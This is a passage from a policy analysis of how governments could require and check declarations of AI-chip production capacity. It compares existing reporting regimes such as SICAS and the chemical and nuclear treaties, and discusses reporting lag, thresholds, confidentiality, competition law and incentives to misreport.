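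The building would be much larger than one might expect for 40 or 278 wafers a month. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, so even a tiny production line needs at least one of each kind of machine, a clean room, very pure water, a supply of specialised chemicals and engineers who can make the process work. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect secret fabs in the next few years because such a plant would be so large and complex. Satellite images of construction, orders for equipment and the recruitment of experienced staff could all reveal the project.

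It would be easier to hide the wafers in a fab that inspectors already know about. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The 278 wafers in the table are less than half a percent of that, and SMIC could record them as failed phone chips or test wafers. Memory for the accelerators would not be a serious obstacle either. With eight stacks each, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 80,000 stacks, or 0.6 percent of the stockpile that Chinese companies built up in 2024.

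A project to make a million H100-equivalents a year would be much harder to conceal. If it used the older process, it would need nearly half of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity, or a separate fab with at least seven lithography machines of the kind in the example. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own fabs and that export controls do not cover all of them, so an authority could not assume that SMIC's declaration included all of China's advanced production.

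Tracking lithography machines may be the best way to look for a secret fab. Epoch AI expects that China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then, a secret fab there would need imported machines, and their makers know how many they delivered, to whom and when. Inspectors could ask to see each machine, and if an owner could not show them one, they would have reason to search for a fab using it.

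## What a fast-moving commercial market changes

AI chip output more than doubles every year, and the companies behind it keep secret many of the figures a declaration would contain. Most existing reporting duties developed around slower-moving industries or a few state workshops. The table compares these duties with SICAS, a programme in which chipmakers voluntarily pooled their capacity figures from 1994 to 2011. A press release, SICAS (2009), describes the programme's rules.

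| Regime | Who declares | Unit | Threshold | Frequency | Check | Secrecy rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, component makers | State | "Scale of operations", in the state's choice of unit | Any of 15 listed activities | Yearly | Visits to resolve a question | IAEA confidentiality rules, managed access | Set by national law |
| Iran deal | Iran | Number of rotor tubes and bellows | None | Initial inventory, then changes | Counts, cameras and seals | IAEA confidentiality rules | Loss of sanctions relief |
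| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | State, from company reports | Kilograms or tonnes a year | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | Yearly, plus a forecast | Routine inspections | OPCW confidentiality rules | In the US, $5,000 per failure to report, before inflation |
| US section 705 | Company | Whatever BIS asks for | Set for each survey | One survey at a time | Records and inspections | Secret unless secrecy harms national defence | $10,000 and a year in prison; contempt fines |
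| EU Chips Act | Company | Capacity and capabilities | Declared crisis | On request | Not established | Use only for the act's purposes | €300,000 |
| US monthly export reports | Exporter | Chips and computing power per shipment | Exception for five countries | Monthly | Not established | Secret unless release is in the national interest | Up to twice the value of the transaction |
| MIRI draft treaty, factories | State | Left to an annex | Left to an annex | Left to an annex | Monitoring from fabrication onwards | The US and China see everything | Halt to production |
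| SICAS | Company, voluntarily | Thousands of wafers a week | None | Quarterly | None described | World totals only | None |

No row combines a fixed unit of capacity, monthly reporting and a penalty large enough to matter to a chipmaker. The US export reports come closest, but they don't cover capacity.

### Reporting lag

On the Additional Protocol's yearly schedule, the IAEA may not learn about a workshop's output in January until about 16 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means that it doubles every nine months. Over 16 months, that comes to:

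2.5^(16/12) ≈ 3.4

If the industry produced the equivalent of 1 million H100s in January, it would be producing about 3.4 million a month by the time the report arrived.

The estimate dates from 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. It may still be slowing, but Epoch AI says the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in its sales. Even if output doubled only once a year, the January figure would be too low by a factor of 2.5.

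A yearly total is more recent than the January figures in it, but the authority has to rely on it until the next one arrives. The table measures age from the middle of the period each report covers and assumes steady growth of 2.5-fold a year.

| Reporting schedule | Age on arrival | Output by then, as a multiple of the reported rate | Age just before the next report | Output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
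| Yearly, due 15 May (nuclear) | 10.5 months | 2.2 | 22.5 months | 5.6 |
| Yearly, due 31 March (chemical) | 9 months | 2.0 | 21 months | 5.0 |
| Quarterly, seven weeks after the quarter ends (SICAS) | 3 months | 1.3 | 6 months | 1.6 |
| Monthly, on the next month's first business day (US exports) | 0.5 months | 1.04 | 1.5 months | 1.1 |

On the nuclear schedule, an authority's figure could be less than a fifth of current output, even if every company reported honestly and on time.

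Chip production can also change direction between two yearly reports. According to SICAS, utilisation of integrated-circuit capacity rose from 56.8 to 77.8 percent in the second quarter of 2009, as the industry recovered from the financial crisis. For foundry wafers, it rose from about 50 to 83 percent. A yearly average would have hidden both the slump and the speed of the recovery.

Figures in some units go out of date faster than others. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, around 65 percent more than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster (Epoch AI). Total wafer capacity grows much more slowly. Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported that it was about 14 percent higher in mid-2006 than a year earlier. A yearly report might therefore be enough for a fab's clean-room size and list of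 machines, but accelerator output needs a monthly one.

### Thresholds and lists that go out of date

A reporting rule also has to define what counts as an AI chip. Governments usually set a performance threshold, and designers can respond by making chips that fall just below it.

The export rules of October 2022 controlled chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold nearly 240,000 of them by the end of 2023. BIS changed its test in October 2023, and Nvidia then introduced the H20, which had much less processing power. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 total about 963,000 H20s.

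Nvidia sold more than a third as many H20s in 2024 as H100s and H200s combined, but a production declaration that used the export thresholds of the time would have left out every H20. The H20s had only about 5 percent as much total computing power, but processing speed understates their usefulness. The H20 reads data from its memory faster than an H100 does, which matters a great deal for running finished AI models. An authority that wants to know what factories can make should therefore set a low threshold and ask for separate figures for each model.

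A fixed threshold covers more and more companies as chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers has risen about 1.6-fold a year. The cluster threshold that BIS proposed in 2024 equaled about 100,000 H100s. At that rate of improvement, about 62,500 new chips would reach it after one year and 24,000 after three. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report, but that number would have grown even if companies had bought no more chips than before.

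The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s has become outdated even faster. A typical server holds eight of Nvidia's B200s, which already exceed the limit. The draft may well be meant to cover a single server, but its monitoring system would then have to register far more owners than a reader would expect from a limit of 16 chips.

Lists of products and processes also go out of date. In 2009 the finest category in SICAS's statistics was "below 0.08 micrometres", or 80 nanometres. SICAS had created it only two years earlier by splitting an older category, but Intel was already selling processors made on a 45-nanometre process, so the most advanced chips shared a category with older ones. A form that listed "HBM3e" and "CoWoS" today would already omit HBM4 and Intel's packaging.

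### What capacity figures reveal

A foundry's utilisation affects its bargaining power. If the hypothetical fab's customers learned that 20 percent of its capacity was idle, they could ask for a discount. If they learned that it was full, they might order earlier or offer more money. IFP reports that some customers have offered TSMC double the regular price to secure supply.

A breakdown of capacity by customer is more sensitive than a total. Nvidia reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output, while TSMC could not give Google all the packaging capacity it had requested through Broadcom. If Google knew Nvidia's exact bookings for the next year, it could estimate how many accelerators Nvidia would have available to sell and when, and how much it would have to offer for the remaining slots.

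Rival manufacturers would be most interested in expansion plans. A memory maker that knew its competitors were about to add a lot of HBM capacity might delay its own factory to keep prices high, or build sooner to win customers first. Governments can have a commercial interest too. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025, so if TSMC reported its capacity to Washington, it would be informing a part-owner of a competitor.

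But companies have a weaker case for keeping overall capacity secret, because anyone can already buy estimates of it. SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip-making equipment and materials, sells the *World Fab Forecast*, which lists wafer capacity by company and quarter. It compiles the forecast from public information and checks it by making up to 50 inquiries a week and visiting chipmakers. An official declaration would be more accurate, but a competitor would probably learn less from a plant's total capacity than from its yields or its customers' orders.

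### Why the industry's own statistics ended

SICAS came close to being a regular declaration of capacity and utilisation. Five industry associations, from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, supported it. In 2009 it had 27 members, and any chipmaker could join.

Four times a year, each member reported its capacity and the number of wafers it had started, by region, to an outside data collector. A central agency combined the figures and released only world totals. Nobody except the data collectors, not even the members, could see any other figures.

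Each member reported on its own factories worldwide and left out production it outsourced, to avoid counting any wafer twice. Members calculated capacity as if each plant ran 24 hours a day, 7 days a week and 52 weeks a year, whereas the chemical treaty does not specify working hours.

SICAS converted most wafers to 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, so the 425,800 large wafers that members could start each week in mid-2009 counted as about 958,100. This made factories easier to compare but made the figures easier to misread. Semiconductor Digest gave world capacity as 1,744.4 wafers a week when the unit was thousands of wafers, and SICAS's 2009 release made the same mistake in one total. A thousandfold error is easy to spot, but a reader who mistook 8-inch equivalents for 12-inch wafers would be wrong by a factor of 2.25 and might not notice.

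The totals also covered too much capacity to reveal a single plant. If the hypothetical fab uses 12-inch wafers, its capacity of 10,000 a month equals about 5,200 8-inch wafers a week. SICAS reported world capacity of 2.04 million 8-inch wafers a week at the end of 2011, so a fab that could make 168,000 accelerators a month would have accounted for about 0.25% of the total.

Taiwan's two largest foundries, TSMC and UMC, and the memory maker Nanya left the chip industry's capacity survey in 2011. Their departure took effect with the second-quarter figures and made comparisons with earlier quarters invalid in most categories, according to Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011). The US Semiconductor Industry Association said it would try to bring TSMC back but failed, and on 29 February 2012 it announced that the report for the last quarter of 2011 would be the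 final one.

TSMC told EE Times that it considered detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process and type of technology, to be trade secrets, though it still gave investors its overall utilisation. UMC said it had left the capacity-reporting programme because it would have been the only Taiwanese contract foundry remaining, and the results would have reflected "a data pool of one". EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) also quotes a market researcher who estimated that the programme covered 88 percent of world capacity in the 1990s, 70 percent just before the Taiwanese companies left, and 57 percent afterwards.

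SICAS had already lost much of its coverage before TSMC withdrew, though its last report still covered more than half of the industry. But the missing companies were the most important ones for anyone interested in foundries. The week SICAS ended, Intel and AMD also confirmed that they had left a separate programme that pooled chip sales figures, because they no longer found it valuable.

Outsiders could not fully replace SICAS's data. In *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, Jewell (2014) divided TSMC's and UMC's wafer shipments by their published capacity and got a utilisation of more than 100 percent in some quarters, which he attributed to differences in definitions and timing. For the first quarter of 2009, the same method gives 35 percent, compared with about 50 percent in SICAS's foundry statistics. SICAS included other companies' foundry wafers, which explains some of the difference.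 It also counted wafers when they entered production, while Jewell counted them when they left, and at the start of a recovery a fab starts more wafers than it ships.

A compulsory programme would keep TSMC from leaving, but it would not solve UMC's problem. Statistical offices commonly withhold a total if it has fewer than three contributors or if one contributor dominates it. TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking, so a world total for advanced foundry wafers would be close to TSMC's own figure.

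Even a total that combines three companies' figures can reveal too much. Suppose the three HBM makers can process 600,000 wafers a month, including 250,000 at Samsung. If an authority published the total, Samsung would know that SK hynix and Micron had 350,000 between them. If Samsung could also estimate Micron's capacity at 100,000, give or take 10 percent, it would know SK hynix's to within 4 percent.

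### Competition and securities law

Competition law is strict about this kind of exchange because rivals who know each other's capacity can restrict supply without discussing prices. In 2005 the memory makers Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay a combined $485 million in fines. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. The industry is still careful, and antitrust lawyers attended the whole of a meeting at which members of the World Semiconductor Council reviewed market data, according to the council's joint statement (WSC, 2026).

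In *John Deere v Commission* (1998), the EU's highest court upheld a decision against British tractor suppliers that had shared detailed sales figures with each other, even without evidence of price-fixing. The market was highly concentrated, and the exchange reduced the uncertainty that makes companies compete.

Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had a rough test for health care surveys that other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic needed at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25 percent of it. The agencies withdrew the test because they considered it too lenient. Statistics on HBM would fail it because there are only three major producers, and statistics on advanced packaging would fail because TSMC does most of it.

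None of this prevents a government from requiring each company to report separately. The legal danger arises when competitors see the figures, through publication or an industry committee. The simplest solution is for companies to report only to the government, but they would then lose one of the main benefits of voluntary programmes, which they join partly to see the totals.

Securities law is easier to reconcile with a confidential declaration. The American rule against selective disclosure, Regulation FD, mainly covers what a company tells investors and market professionals, and it exempts foreign private issuers such as TSMC and ASML. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company that passes inside information to someone else in the course of its work must normally publish it at the same time, unless the recipient has a duty of confidentiality. A declaration law should therefore explicitly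 impose that duty on every official and contractor who sees ASML's figures.

Officials could also profit from the information companies report. If a foundry's utilisation fell from 95 to 70 percent in a month, an official who saw the figures could avoid a large loss by selling its shares before the quarterly results. Insider-trading laws already cover this in the United States and the EU, but an international body would need its own restrictions on staff investments, because its employees may have immunity from national courts.

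If the authority does publish totals, it should release them to everyone at a time fixed in advance, as statistical offices do with employment figures. Otherwise investors would have a strong incentive to look for leaks.

### Shared production lines and several governments

Chipmakers can also raise AI output without adding capacity. IFP expects TSMC to reach between 140,000 and 200,000 wafer starts a month on its 3-nanometre process by the end of 2026. If AI's share of those wafers rose from 60 to 86 percent, as SemiAnalysis projects for 2027, while capacity stayed at 170,000, AI wafer starts would grow from 102,000 to about 146,000 a month. That would raise AI output by 43 percent with no change in declared capacity.

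IFP distinguishes between products that compete for the same part and products that compete for much of the same manufacturing equipment. The H200 and B200 use the same HBM stacks, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without any supplier changing its production. Switching is slower when products share equipment but not parts, because memory makers plan the conversion of a line from one type of HBM to another well in advance. Competition for memory also affects chips for other markets. Nvidia reportedly expected to cut production of some gaming processors by 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI.

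A declaration could ask how many wafers a plant could devote to AI chips within one, three and six months if it stopped making everything else. The answers would be estimates, and inspectors would have trouble testing them without watching a conversion. But these estimates would be more useful to a government worried about a sudden build-up than a figure for current AI production alone.

Chip companies also manufacture in more than one country. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts each factory in the country where it is located, so the same company can appear in several countries' totals. Suppose a foundry can start 80,000 wafers a month in Taiwan and 20,000 in the United States. If Washington asks the company for its worldwide capacity and Taipei asks only about local plants, Washington will record 100,000 and Taipei 80,000. Adding the two figures would count the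 Taiwanese fabs twice.

SICAS avoided double counting by having each company report all its own plants, separated by region. Finished accelerators need a similar rule, because a designer in California, a foundry in Taiwan and a memory maker in South Korea could all truthfully say they helped make the same 168,000 accelerators. The company that completes the packaging is probably the best to report them, since an accelerator does not exist until then. The others would report wafers, processors and memory stacks.

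Governments would still have to reconcile their records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with chip smuggling worth more than $3 billion. Trade records alone cannot prove smuggling, but a large gap in one direction is more suspicious than the small, scattered mismatches common in chemical declarations.

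### Reasons to overstate or understate

A company may want to report a high or a low figure depending on how the government will use it. A company applying for factory subsidies has reason to promise a lot of capacity, while one that might have to accept priority orders during a shortage may prefer to report little spare capacity.

When an export cap is set as a share of domestic shipments, companies have a reason to overstate those shipments. H200 sales to China are capped at 50 percent of American shipments, so a company that falsely reported shipping 10,000 chips to American customers could export another 5,000, worth $135 million at the reported Chinese price.

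A limit on production would normally encourage companies to understate their output. But while governments were still negotiating the limit, companies would have a reason to overstate it if quotas were going to be based on past production. Suppose each producer's quota were half its output in a base year. A fab that made 168,000 accelerators a month would get a quota of 84,000, but if it persuaded the authority that it had made 200,000, it would get 100,000. Governments could reduce this temptation by choosing a base year that ended before they announced the talks, because companies would already have invoiced their customers by then.

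Using the same figures for investors and the government also discourages false reporting. A company that told investors a production line was full but told the government it was half empty would risk a securities-fraud case or a penalty for misreporting to the government. This works less well for unlisted companies and for companies such as Huawei, whose government may want the same false figure as the company.

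### Limits on agency staff

Faster reports create more work for BIS, which already struggles to keep up with its foundry rules. Chip designers from allied countries had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status, but that month BIS extended the deadline to 31 December because it needed more time to process applications, according to S&P Global (2026). A former senior BIS official said the extension let those designers carry on as before. An industry group whose members include the major chipmakers supported a proposed $215 million increase in BIS's budget.

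Resolving discrepancies between reports would be harder than collecting the forms. Suppose an authority compares figures for 75 pairs of suppliers and customers every month, or 900 comparisons a year. If 70 percent do not match, as with the larger chemical transfers declared for 2023, resolving the 630 discrepancies at two working days each would take about six people full time. Yearly comparisons would take only about half of one person's time, but they would leave a false figure undetected for much longer. Six people is a small team for a government, but finding people who understand chip production well enough to recognise an implausible yield may be harder than paying them.

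### Remedies and their costs

A company could notify the authority whenever something important changed, as well as filing regular reports, much as the chemical treaty requires notice of some additional activity. For chips, the trigger could be a new production line, the arrival of a lithography machine or a 20 percent change in monthly output. At the industry's present growth rate, output rises 20 percent in less than two and a half months, so a typical producer would file about five notices a year.

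If companies file a notice only after a 20 percent change, the authority's figure could be wrong by up to 20 percent between notices. Companies must measure each change from their last declaration, not from the previous month, or they could grow by 19 percent every month without ever filing. A 10 percent trigger would halve the possible error but double the number of notices. Physical events such as the arrival of a machine are better triggers because they are easier to check and happen months before output rises.

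Monthly reports in ranges would protect companies better, but they would be less accurate and less timely. If an authority copied the tenfold ranges used for some chemicals, a producer growing at the industry's rate could take up to two and a half years to move from one range to the next. With narrower ranges, such as 160,000 to 200,000 accelerators, the move would take up to three months.

Even these ranges would be too wide for comparing one company's report with another's. If memory makers reported only that they had delivered between 1.2 and 1.5 million stacks, the range could hide the memory for 37,500 accelerators. Ranges are therefore more suitable for publication than for the authority's own files.

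A neutral custodian could hold the exact figures instead, as one does for SEMI's statistics on chip-making equipment. Each month, manufacturers send their billings in 22 equipment categories to DMA Financial Services, an independent firm. DMA checks the data and gives SEMI only summaries. SEMI says its programmes cover more than 80 percent of the industry, which suggests that competitors will trust an outsider with monthly figures if they get something useful in return.

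For AI chips, a custodian could calculate the material balances and tell governments only where the figures did not match. It might report, for example, that a packaging plant had received 256,000 more HBM stacks than it could account for, without disclosing the plant's customers. The checks would take time. SICAS published its results about seven weeks after the end of each quarter, but a custodian with a narrower task could probably work faster.

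Accuracy would suffer mainly because governments could not look for problems the custodian had missed. Companies in SEMI's programmes have little reason to lie to it, but a company evading a production limit would have a strong reason to lie to the custodian. Governments would need the right to see the underlying records when a discrepancy remained unexplained. The custodian's location would also matter, because its home government might be able to subpoena the whole database, and blocking laws could stop some companies from contributing. SEMI instructs companies to send their data by secure fax or email, but the custodian would need better security because a leak would do far more damage than one from SEMI's programmes.

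Delayed publication lets the authority use current figures while competitors see only old ones. But other governments and outside researchers, who may be the people most likely to notice an error, also have to wait. Public data on AI hardware are often fragmented and incomplete, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so even late figures would help them.

The right delay before publication depends on the type of figure. At current growth, an output figure published after three months would still be about 80 percent of the latest one, and a competitor could easily adjust for the difference. After a year, it would be 40 percent. Capacity figures would remain sensitive for longer because factories last for many years, and plans for new factories might have to stay confidential until construction began.

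A technical body could update the thresholds and lists without a new treaty or law, but it might not use that power. Mayhew found that in 25 years the IAEA's Board had never used its power to amend the nuclear annexes. A better rule would set a date for each review and list new kinds of chip by default until the body decided to remove them. The presumption in BIS's foundry rule works similarly.

If performance per chip keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, a threshold reviewed yearly could fall up to 60 percent behind, and one reviewed every six months up to about 26 percent. More frequent reviews would give companies less time to adapt their records, and each change would make new figures harder to compare with old ones, as happened with SICAS figures when its membership changed. Companies could report under both the old and new definitions for one quarter so the authority could tell a change in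 production from a change in definitions.
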